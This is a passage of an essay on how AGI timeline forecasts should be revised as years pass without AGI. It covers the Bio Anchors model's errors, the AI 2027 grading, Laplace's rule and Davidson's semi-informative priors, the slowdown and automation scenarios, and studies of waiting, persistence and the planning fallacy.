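When a forecast has several parts, a surprise usually comes from only some of them. The best-documented example is a forecast that put AGI too late, the Bio Anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI, then estimated how soon developers could afford it. Its median date was 2053.

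Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the model using John Crox's report card on Tom Davidson's updated version. The key quantity is *effective compute*, which is available computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

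The size of the effect is easy to check, because

years needed = log(required growth in effective compute) / log(growth per year).

Suppose AGI needed a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or less than 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would shorten the 22 years to about 13. When Crox put the corrected figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

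Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then lowered that rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that transforms the economy. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 system was an easy task. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

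Suppose a forecaster had noticed in 2023 that AI was ahead of this model and moved the whole distribution twenty years earlier. Her median might have been about right, but she would have kept the wrong growth rate, so AI would have continued to surprise her every year. She also couldn't have said how much the date should change if spending on chips slowed down. Finding and correcting the faulty parameter solves both problems and keeps the estimates that were working.

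The original interval was also too narrow at the early end, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress. The corrected date of 2030 is still unconfirmed, since AGI by Cotra's standard has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten shows only that the date matches current opinion.

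The worst score in the *AI 2027* grading needs the same kind of diagnosis. In the newsletter Second Thoughts, Steve Newman argued that uplift is the most important component of the forecast, because the takeoff depends on AI speeding up its own development, and uplift was running at only 17% of the predicted pace. Extrapolating that pace would move the end of the takeoff from 2027 to 2041. Kokotajlo replied that uplift was growing about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point. The team had overestimated uplift in early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. If he is right, uplift will stay about nine months behind the forecast, which puts the end of the takeoff in autumn 2028.

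Forecasters should add a delay to the predicted date only once if it came from a wrong starting point, but a delay caused by slow progress grows with the time left. Here the two explanations give predicted dates almost thirteen years apart.

Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, and the team revised its starting estimate after a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. But the explanation depends on a slope that nobody has measured well, and the AI Futures Project wrote in a reply to readers on its blog that it wished it had better estimates. METR (2026) called the data from its next experiment an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, which probably makes the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not time people accurately when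 they ran several AI agents at once. According to the August grading, METR's results implied that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times on average in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate was two.

### What early milestones leave untested

Some late milestones matter little for the date of AGI. In the August grading, the team's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, but research doesn't slow down when fewer people than expected are thinking about AI. A company's valuation reflects interest rates and investors' moods as well as its technology. Revenue is a better sign, because customers pay for what AI can do for them, though it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt new tools. A forecaster should weight each measure by how much she would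 change her AGI date if she learned only that result.

Other measures stop working as AI improves. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must slow near the top even if AI progress doesn't. SWE-bench Verified also turned out to have flawed tests, and some models had seen its problems in training, which led OpenAI to stop treating it as a good measure of coding ability. Task lengths have no such ceiling, but Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what length would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length would. *METR Time Horizons* therefore allows that AI could saturate today's benchmarks without reaching AGI. In that case, even a pace of 1.0 on every benchmark would be weak evidence about the date.

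The hardest problem is feedback from AI that speeds up AI research, though this feedback does not by itself invalidate the formula. *AI 2027* already includes it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by 1.5 times in early 2026, with an intelligence explosion the following year. If the same events happened in the same order but every stage took 1/0.65 times as long, the formula would be exactly right, even with the acceleration.

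But people did most of the research in 2025, and AI is supposed to do most of it during the takeoff, so the pace of the first stage may be a poor guide to the pace of the second. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, with ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a huge leap, and that success in predicting the first doesn't support the second. Suppose the first 21 months run at a pace of 0.65, so that the takeoff starts in December 2027. If the takeoff then lasts a year, as in the scenario, it ends in December 2028. If it runs at a third of the predicted pace, it ends in December 2030, and we can't tell from the grading of 2025 which is right.

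The pace also varied before any takeoff. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A pace measured over nine months can therefore go out of date quickly, and by different amounts for different measures.

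By November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that feedback had become significant. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a level reached five months sooner than in *AI 2027*. Yet three months earlier, the same group had judged that events overall were running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. They extended the new trend in two ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions, with no further acceleration, reached a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Their full model, which includes further automation, gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, and a later date when they also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May. As Zvi notes, small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change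 the dates dramatically.

The new evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, and the doubled pace refers to scores on well-specified tests. If the 1.7 is right, the AI Futures Project's model has also failed, since even its most aggressive version in August gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues found several parameters that might be responsible, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

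## Does each year without AGI make the next year more or less likely to bring it?

Milestones help a forecaster only if she trusts them as a guide to AGI. She could also start from a much simpler record, the 70 years from 1956 to the end of 2026 in which researchers tried to build AGI without success. Another failure in 2027 could make success in 2028 seem less likely, because the task looks harder, or more likely, because researchers have made another year of progress. Both effects can operate at once, and forecasters disagree about which is larger.

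### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the past n days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day but unknown, and that before the first day every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The answer is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an event has failed to happen n times in a row, the same reasoning gives the chance that it happens on the next attempt:

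1 / (n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains the formula by adding two imaginary observations, one success and one failure, before the real ones. The estimate is then the share of successes among all the observations, real and imaginary.

If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. It falls to 1/73 if 2027 passes without AGI. As in the example of the released prisoners, each failure makes it less plausible that the unknown chance is high.

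The rule starts out far too optimistic. In 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Davidson argues that some of this optimism still affects the rule's estimates today. Only the record of failure lowers the rule's probability, so it leaves out the reasons people already had to expect that AGI would be hard.

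The early answers also depend on the unit of time. The rule gives a chance of AGI within the first ten years of 99% if an attempt lasts a month, 91% if it lasts a year and 83% if it lasts two years. The unit matters less as failures accumulate. After 70 years, the chance for the next ten years is 12.5% with monthly attempts and 12.3% with yearly ones.

Making the attempts ever shorter removes the unit altogether. Suppose each year contains k attempts. After T years without AGI, the chance of another t years without it is (kT + 1)/(kT + kt + 1). As k grows, the two 1s stop mattering, which leaves

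T / (T + t).

Epoch AI has published this time-invariant version, which uses the same formula as Gott's rule. After 70 years without AGI, it gives a 70/80 (87.5%) chance that the next ten will also pass without it. The hazard rate is 1/T, where T is the number of years so far without AGI. It is now about 1.4% a year and falls slowly.

This solves the problem of units but makes the other one worse, because 1/T is infinite at the start. The formula also gives a 50% chance of success in the second year after one failed year, and the same chance of success in the next 30 years after 30 failed ones. Davidson thinks the first probability should be much lower. After one year, the main reason to doubt that AGI is close is that it always looked difficult, and another failed year adds almost nothing to that doubt.

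### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson, who also built the updated version of the Bio Anchors model, wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures for the time, researchers and computing power devoted to AI, plus the news that AGI does not exist yet. He calls what this person should believe a *semi-informative prior*, which needs four inputs.

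The *start time* is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956. One could argue for 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counted fully, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 4.2% to 0.22%. Because technology hardly changed in most of those years, Davidson weights them by technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts for only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

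The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt. Davidson estimates it from other difficult projects. For example, he lists 11 successful research efforts, with a median duration of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed efforts, he cautiously assumes that a field like AI has a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to 1/300 for the first year. He gets about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures. He settles on 1/300, within a plausible range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, but calls all of these arguments fairly weak.

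The number of *virtual successes*, which generalises Laplace's imaginary success, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. A higher number means more confidence about how hard AGI is. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the estimate to 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson finds the drop much too large with 0.1 and much too small with ten, and uses one virtual success for most of his results.

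The *trial definition* specifies what counts as an attempt. If it is a calendar year, and the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures and with v virtual successes,

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. As v grows without limit, the chance of success on the next trial approaches 1/N however many trials have failed, so the hazard rate is constant. With one virtual success, 70 years of failure lower the chance as follows:

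| First-trial probability | Chance for 2027 | Chance for 2028 if 2027 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 1/73 |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 1/171 |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 1/371 |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 1/1,071 |

With Davidson's preferred 1/300, 70 years without AGI have lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth, and one more year lowers it by about a quarter of one percent of its current value. But the median date slips by two years for each year that passes, as under Gott's rule. It is 369 years away at the start of 2027 and 370 at the start of 2028.

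In the report, decades of failure to build AGI lower the estimate only slightly, so they are weak evidence that AGI is far off. A sceptic's low estimate must come mostly from the belief, held before anyone tried, that AGI would be very hard. The same holds for doubts about whether AGI is possible at all. Someone who gave a 20% chance in 1956 that AGI is impossible should have raised it to just 23% by 2020 if she accepted a first-trial probability of 1/300. She should have reached 52% only if she had expected quick success, with a first-trial probability of 1/20.

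Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the method, mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is his probability of AGI by 2036 when trials are calendar years. His first-trial probability is 1/300, or about 0.3%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of a trial, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, and with far more powerful computers. Davidson therefore considers two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI will take.

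For researchers, he adjusts the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014, gets the same results as with calendar years. AI has grown faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year in the two decades before his report. At that rate, a year contains about ten and a half trials instead of four, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half years at 4.3% growth. The 64 years to 2020 become about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the figure for calendar years.

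Faster growth thus has two effects. It adds past failures, which lowers the chance per trial, and it packs more trials into each future year. In general,

chance per year ≈ trials per year × chance per trial.

Without AGI, the chance per trial can only fall in this model. The chance per year can still rise if trials speed up enough.

One of Davidson's models, based on computing power, shows how unequal the two factors can be. It starts counting at 10²¹ operations, roughly what a program that needs as much computation as a human brain would use in two weeks of testing. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 tenfold increases of that amount, or by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of what all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, had used about 3 × 10²³ operations, so about two and a half of those increases had already passed without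 AGI. The chance that the next one would bring AGI was 1/(20 + 2.5 + 1), or 4.3%. If it didn't, the chance for the one after would be 4.1%.

If computation grows tenfold in a year, that year therefore has about a 4% chance of bringing AGI. If growth slows so that a tenfold increase takes eight years, the yearly chance falls to about 0.5%. A tenfold increase that fails to bring AGI changes the chance by a twentieth of its value, while the slowdown cuts it to an eighth.

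The definition of a trial also determines how strongly a year without AGI counts as evidence. If a trial is a 1% increase in computation, a year in which computation grew tenfold contains 231 trials, and a year of 10% growth contains about ten. Counting by calendar year would treat each as one failure, though the first is much stronger evidence.

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts researchers and 15% if he counts computation. To combine them, he gives each of these three models a starting weight of 30%, leaves 10% for AGI being impossible, and then reduces the weights of the models that had assigned a higher probability to AGI by 2020. This gives a combined estimate of 8%. If AGI had also failed to arrive by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 4.6%. With a constant hazard rate, losing five of the sixteen years would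 have lowered it only to about 5.6%, so the average chance for each remaining year also falls.

That condition has now been met under Davidson's demanding definition. But a current estimate from his method would also require replacing his 2020 projections of computation and research effort with the actual figures since then.

### What the trials leave out

The framework has met strong objections, some of which Davidson raises himself. A commenter under *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an online copy of Epoch AI's guide, doubts that a "first trial" can be clearly defined or given a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials, and calls the prior useless. Davidson's best answer is that a forecaster can do without trials by estimating directly how likely the first 100 years of effort were to succeed and choosing the curve to match. Then it makes no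 difference whether she divides the effort into years or months. But she still has to choose that probability with very little evidence and no formula.

*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), one of the reviews that Davidson commissioned, opens by saying that good mathematical papers state their assumptions and conclusions in the introduction, while others scatter their assumptions throughout. The final version of Davidson's report states its inputs and their ranges in the summary. The ranges are so wide that Davidson considers any probability from 1% to 18% plausible for AGI by 2036, and he says that he set the weights by intuition.

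The chance per trial was not constant in the early years. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970, because researchers had to invent so much else first. Davidson therefore also simulates AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete one after another. The yearly chance then starts very low, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. If AGI takes ten steps, and the chance of success within 100 years is the same as before, the yearly chance rises above the simple model's after about 50 years. From then on, the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

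They agree so closely because the step model leaves the number of remaining steps unknown. Each year without AGI shows only that at least one step remains. Forecasters know more than this, and the answer changes a lot when they use it. Suppose AGI requires several independent capabilities, each of which follows Laplace's rule starting in 1956. The chances as of 2020 then depend on how many capabilities were still missing.

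| Capabilities still missing in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |

If three capabilities are missing, the average chance of AGI per year is about six times as high after 2036 as before it, because researchers need time to finish all three. The hazard rate for AGI rises even though the estimate for each capability alone keeps falling.

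A year can also end without AGI and still bring it closer. If researchers complete one of three missing capabilities, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises in this example from 0.8% to 4%. A year in which they complete none lowers that chance. Davidson warns that treating the capabilities as independent is a very strong assumption, since even a thousand earlier successes would not raise the model's estimate that the next capability will be easy. Even so, the example shows that a count of failed years leaves out how much researchers achieved in each one.

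Davidson deliberately leaves out this kind of evidence, including how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving, though he accepts that for some people it is the most important evidence. His yearly chances are therefore a starting point, and they are well below the 10% or 20% given by the forecaster in the first table. The relation between trials and years is more widely useful than these chances, because the two main arguments about the near future both concern the number of trials per year.

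### "This decade or bust"

One argument holds that the chance of AGI is unusually high now and will soon drop. AI has improved largely because companies have used much more computation and hired many more researchers each year. Neither can grow faster than the economy forever. If AGI comes from growth in these inputs, it is most likely to come while they are growing fast, and if it hasn't come by the time they slow, the wait could be long. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version is "this decade or bust". Benjamin Todd's case for AGI by 2030 also relies on this expected slowdown, and Ord expects progress to slow too.

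Davidson's projections show how large the drop could be. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. In his aggressive scenario, spending on the largest training run also rises from about $5 million to $100 billion. Together these increase the computation used in the largest run by about 6.3 factors of ten in 16 years, only two of them from lower prices. If spending then stopped growing and prices kept falling at the same rate, trials would arrive at less than a third of their previous rate. Another tenfold rise in spending would bring the cost of a single training run to $1 trillion.

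A forecaster who accepts this argument might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030, provided it hasn't arrived before that year, and a 3% chance in each later year on the same condition. These numbers are illustrative, but the drop is about as large as the one just described. At the start of 2027, she gives a 65.6% chance (0.9⁴) that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2030. That chance takes almost nine more years to fall to 50%, so her median is late 2039.

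If the four years pass without AGI, her median will then be late 2053, almost 23 years away. Each of those years moves the median about three and a half years later, while each year without AGI after 2030 moves it only one year later.

Her chance for the next year stays at 10% after each of the first three years without AGI, so failure itself has not made her more pessimistic about AI. The chance drops at the end of 2030 because she always expected growth in the inputs to slow then. If companies are still increasing their spending as fast as before in 2031, she should postpone the drop. Two more years at 10% would move her median five years earlier, to late 2048.

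### When AI does the research

The opposite argument is that the chance per year will rise because AI is starting to do AI research. Davidson's report contains an economic model, due to the economist Charles Jones, that helps to show when this would work. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

rate of improvement in A = δ × L × A^φ,

where δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later research easier. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes that each 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the number of trials per year depends on the percentage growth of A.

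As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire and train them. If AI systems do it, L also grows when the technology improves. Suppose that L is proportional to A^λ, so that λ measures how strongly better AI increases the supply of research. Dividing both sides by A gives

percentage growth of A ∝ A^(λ + φ − 1).

Growth speeds up as AI improves if λ + φ is above 1. If the sum is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of research grows, so progress slows even with full automation. When doubling A doubles the supply of research (λ = 1), the outcome depends on whether φ is above or below zero. Davidson cites evidence that φ is below 1, which is consistent with both outcomes. The formula also leaves out the computation that AI researchers would need for their experiments. If companies stopped buying more chips, a lack of computation would probably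 limit automated research.

Doubling the pace of AI research would change the chance of AGI far more than a year of failure would. On the researcher-year definition, with AI research growing by 11% a year since 1956, the chance of AGI in 2027 is about 0.52%. If automation doubled the number of trials per year, the chance would be about 1.04%, and one failed year at that pace would lower it to about 1.03%.

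A forecaster who expects such a speed-up might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, adding five points for each further year that begins without it. The table compares her with the forecaster who expects a slowdown.

| | Slowdown after 2030 | Growing automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2030 | 66% | 58% |
| Median at the start of 2027 | late 2039 | mid-2031 |
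| Median after four years without AGI | late 2053 | early 2033 |
| Chance for 2031 after those four years | 3% | 25% |
| Width of the 80% interval, before and after | 65 and 72 years | 7 and 5 years |

The same four years widen one interval and narrow the other, as the hazard rates at the two ends would predict. They are very weak evidence about which forecast is right, since the likelihood ratio is only 66 to 58 in favor of the slowdown view. An observer who began undecided should give that view a 53% probability.

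### Which evidence bears on the difference

The growth rate of the inputs would distinguish the two views. Each trial is a percentage increase in inputs, so record spending is weak evidence that the chance of AGI remains high. A company that goes from $1 billion to $2 billion for a training run adds as many trials as one that goes from $50 billion to $100 billion. If spending still sets records but grows by 10% a year instead of doubling, trials will accumulate about one-seventh as fast.

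Effective compute grows through better algorithms as well as spending, and it grew much faster than the Bio Anchors model had assumed. If each fixed percentage increase counts as one trial, the actual growth produced nearly twice as many trials a year as the model assumed. This supports the view that the present period is unusually promising, but it also means that the recent years without AGI lower the estimated chance of success per trial slightly more. Because better algorithms contributed so much, a halt in spending would not stop progress, though algorithms may improve more slowly when researchers cannot test them on ever larger systems.

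For the hazard rate to keep rising, each generation of AI must speed up research by more than the last, after allowing for harder problems. Evidence that AI writes code or helps researchers isn't enough to show this. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the strongest sign so far that it has begun to happen. Forecasters inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the report, which in Davidson's framework would raise the yearly chance of AGI by about 70%, many times more than a year without AGI lowers it. But a single estimate of the speed-up's size can't show whether it will continue.

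The timing of AI's contribution to research matters as much as its size. If AI takes over most research before growth in computation slows, the yearly chance of AGI could keep rising through the slowdown. If AI takes over later, the chance could fall for years and then recover. Lifland and Kokotajlo's model includes both effects.

If governments or companies deliberately held back the largest training runs for two years, those years would contain few trials, so the absence of AGI would be weak evidence of how hard it is to build. The forecaster should lower her probability of AGI for those years and restore most of it when development resumes.

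## How do people revise a forecast after its date has passed?

Few people revise a probability correctly as a wait goes on, even in a problem as simple as the desk with eight drawers. Falk and colleagues gave that problem, and a matching one about a late-night bus, to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school students in Massachusetts. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about the bus. One of the two was about the whole search (is the letter in the desk at all?) and the other was about the next step (is it in the next drawer?). Students answered one question with numbers, and for the other said only whether the chance had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

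Of the 61 students, 35 saw that the overall chance keeps falling, and 27 saw that the chance for the next step keeps rising. Only 12 saw both, and nobody got all the numbers right.

In two thirds of the answers, the students had kept one of the original probabilities fixed. Some kept the 80% for the desk, however many drawers were empty. Others kept the 10% for each drawer and took ten points off the total for every empty one. With the same numbers, a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within eight years would make these errors after four years without it:

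| | Chance within the rest of the eight years | Chance for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Keeps the 80% fixed | 80% | 20% |
| Keeps the 10% fixed | 40% | 10% |

The first mistake leaves her too confident about both periods. The second makes her give up on the window too soon and underestimate the probability for the coming year.

Falk and colleagues think many students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what they knew about the letter. Some had also learned in statistics classes that past coin flips don't affect later ones, and wrongly applied this to the drawers.

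Students did better on the version with two locked drawers. A third of a new group of 54 solved it. In a further group of 109, 44% got the overall chance right and 67% got the chance for the next drawer right. All 163 students then tried the bus problem, which has the same structure, and none solved it. A forecaster should probably redo the calculation each time rather than rely on having once understood the principle.

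Teigen and Keren found a similar difficulty in 2007 with 16 versions of a bus problem adapted from Falk and colleagues. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. Either he missed it or it is running very late, and these were equally likely beforehand, so his chance of catching it is 50%. Most people said 10% or 90%, which were correct before he started waiting.

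### Guessing how long something will last

People do much better with durations they know from everyday life. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how long a caller who had already been on hold for three minutes would wait in total. Each student made one prediction about each of five topics. For most topics, the researchers also collected real data and used them to calculate the best prediction, which they took to be the median total given the amount so far.

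The best rule for predicting a total from the amount so far depends on the subject. A film's total takings are usually about 1.5 times its takings so far, because a few films earn far more than the rest. Human lifespans are closer to a normal distribution, so the best guess of a person's lifespan stays near 75 for most ages and then rises to slightly above their present age. The film rule would give a ten-year-old girl only five more years to live. For members of the US House of Representatives, the best guess of total time in office is the time already served plus a constant.

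The students' median answers matched the appropriate rule for lifespans, film lengths, box-office takings, poem lengths and terms in the House. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple distribution.

The students' predictions of how long pharaohs would reign had the right pattern but were too high. The researchers asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. Predictions calculated from that mistaken figure matched the original answers well, so the first group had adjusted sensibly for the time already passed, but from a poor starting point. An AGI forecaster could do the same, and has no past cases against which to check the starting point.

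There was no agreed distribution for time spent on hold, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred the one people seemed to assume from their answers. The best fit was a power law with an exponent of 2.43, which implies that callers expect their total wait to be about a third longer than the wait so far (2 to the power of 1/2.43 is 1.33). The expected end therefore moves 1.33 minutes later for every minute on hold, close to the factor of 1.35 in the data on late IT projects. People evidently expect the remaining time in some waits to grow as the wait goes on.

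These results don't show that individuals revise their own forecasts well. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) objected in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* that the close fit came from averaging many people's answers, and proposed that individuals might use much simpler rules. Each student in the original study also saw only one elapsed time per topic. The study compared students told "three minutes" with others told "eleven minutes", so nobody had to revise an earlier prediction.

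The researchers also had to drop a question about how long marriages last, because 52% of the students answered "forever". AGI forecasters who answer "never" cause the same problem for anyone trying to average their dates.

### When to give up waiting

McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, tested people while they were waiting. They recruited 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall to play a ten-minute computer game. In each round, a light came on, and the player earned 15 cents when it went out after an unknown delay. At any moment the player could take one cent instead and start a new round.

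For half of the players, the delay was equally likely to be any length up to 12 seconds, so the hazard rate rose during each round and the best policy was always to wait. For the other half, a quarter of the delays were under 0.8 seconds and half were under 3.6, but a quarter lasted between about 16 and 90 seconds. The hazard rate therefore fell as a player waited, and the best policy was to take the cent and move on after roughly 1.4 to 3.4 seconds. Players in either group could earn about $11.25 by following their best policy throughout.

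Nobody told the players which kind of delay they faced, but the two groups began to behave differently within about a minute. On a scale where 11 meant always waiting at least 11 seconds, the median player scored 9.7 in the first group and 3.3 in the second. Both groups learned from the delays, but the second, which needed to give up early, earned a median of $7.29, or 65% of the possible amount, while the first earned $10.69, or 95%.

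A later experiment, reported in *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, confirmed that people learn to wait less when waiting isn't worthwhile. Stress made no difference to this learning. In the stressed group, players for whom waiting was worthwhile waited about six and a half seconds longer than those for whom it wasn't.

*Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) argues that giving up, which people often interpret as a failure of self-control, can be rational when the length of a delay is uncertain. Similarly, an investor who backed a company because she expected AGI by 2028 may be right to withdraw in 2029, even if her values and understanding of AI haven't changed.

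But the players could learn from one delay after another, while AGI forecasters have only one unfinished wait.

### Forecasts of one's own work

The players also had no plans of their own to defend. People who forecast their own work usually do, and they are prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect work to go as planned even when they know that most of their similar projects ran late.

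*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five experiments on people's tendency to underestimate how long their tasks will take. In the first, the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. They also asked when the students would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

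| Date requested | Average predicted wait | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Most accurate estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses actually took 55.5 days on average, not counting four students who still had not finished two semesters later. The students had only about an even chance of finishing by the date they called their worst case. Still, their estimates contained useful information, because those who named later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77).

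The second experiment covered everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students were 74% sure on average of finishing their academic tasks on time, but finished only 37% of them on time. They were equally optimistic when the researchers told them the study's purpose was to check their accuracy, so they probably weren't just trying to make a good impression.

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while they made their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the work, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about problems that might come up.

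The researchers then tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group recalled this too, worked out when they would finish this exercise if they kept to their usual habit, and described a plausible way that could happen.

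| | Control | Recalled past work | Connected it to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past didn't make the students noticeably more realistic unless they also connected it to the current task. Even then, their individual predictions were no more accurate. The bias disappeared because some students predicted dates that were too late, which balanced those who were still too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues also couldn't tell whether thinking about the past had helped or whether imagining any slower course of events would have worked as well.

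In the last experiment, other students predicted when members of the control group would finish the exercise. These observers mentioned the person's record more often than the person had (48% against 2.4%). Their predictions averaged 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long, while the people doing the exercise predicted 1.3 days too few.

According to the literature review in *Backward planning*, later studies have found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

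The head of an AI company who forecasts his own company's progress is much like the student writing a thesis, and an independent forecaster is more like the observers. That is a reason to be cautious about company dates, but it doesn't show that outsiders' later dates are right, since the observers were wrong too. The Bio Anchors forecast put AGI too late partly because its author underestimated other people's progress.

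A forecaster could adapt the successful instruction to AGI by listing the milestones she had predicted, working out when AGI would arrive if it were as late or as early as they were, and describing how that might happen. The experiment with the computer exercise suggests that this could remove a consistent bias, but gives no reason to expect that her date would be closer to the truth.

### "Just off on timing"

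Someone who misses a date can easily explain the delay without changing the next forecast. Buehler and colleagues asked students to describe a time they had finished a project late and a time a friend had. Raters scored how temporary the causes were on a seven-point scale, giving the students' explanations of their own lateness an average of 4.7 and their explanations of friends' lateness 3.8. The students also described the causes of their own delays as more specific to the one project. Some of these explanations may have been true, since the students chose which occasions to describe. But a student who attributes every delay to a temporary cause specific to that project will never see a reason to allow more time.

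Experts on politics have similar defences. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts how likely an event was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These two probabilities and the experts' initial confidence in their own view determine how much that confidence should change once the outcome is known.

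Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view. She gives an event a 90% chance if her view is right and a 30% chance if her rival's is. If the event doesn't happen, that outcome had a 10% chance on her view and a 70% chance on his, so the odds that she is right fall from 4:1 to 4:7. Her confidence should drop from 80% to 36%. If she lowers it only to 70%, she has made less than a quarter of the change implied by her own probabilities.

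Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed usually revised their beliefs much less than their earlier answers required. Some argued that an unforeseeable shock had interfered. Others said the event had almost happened, or that it was still going to happen and they had been "just off on timing".

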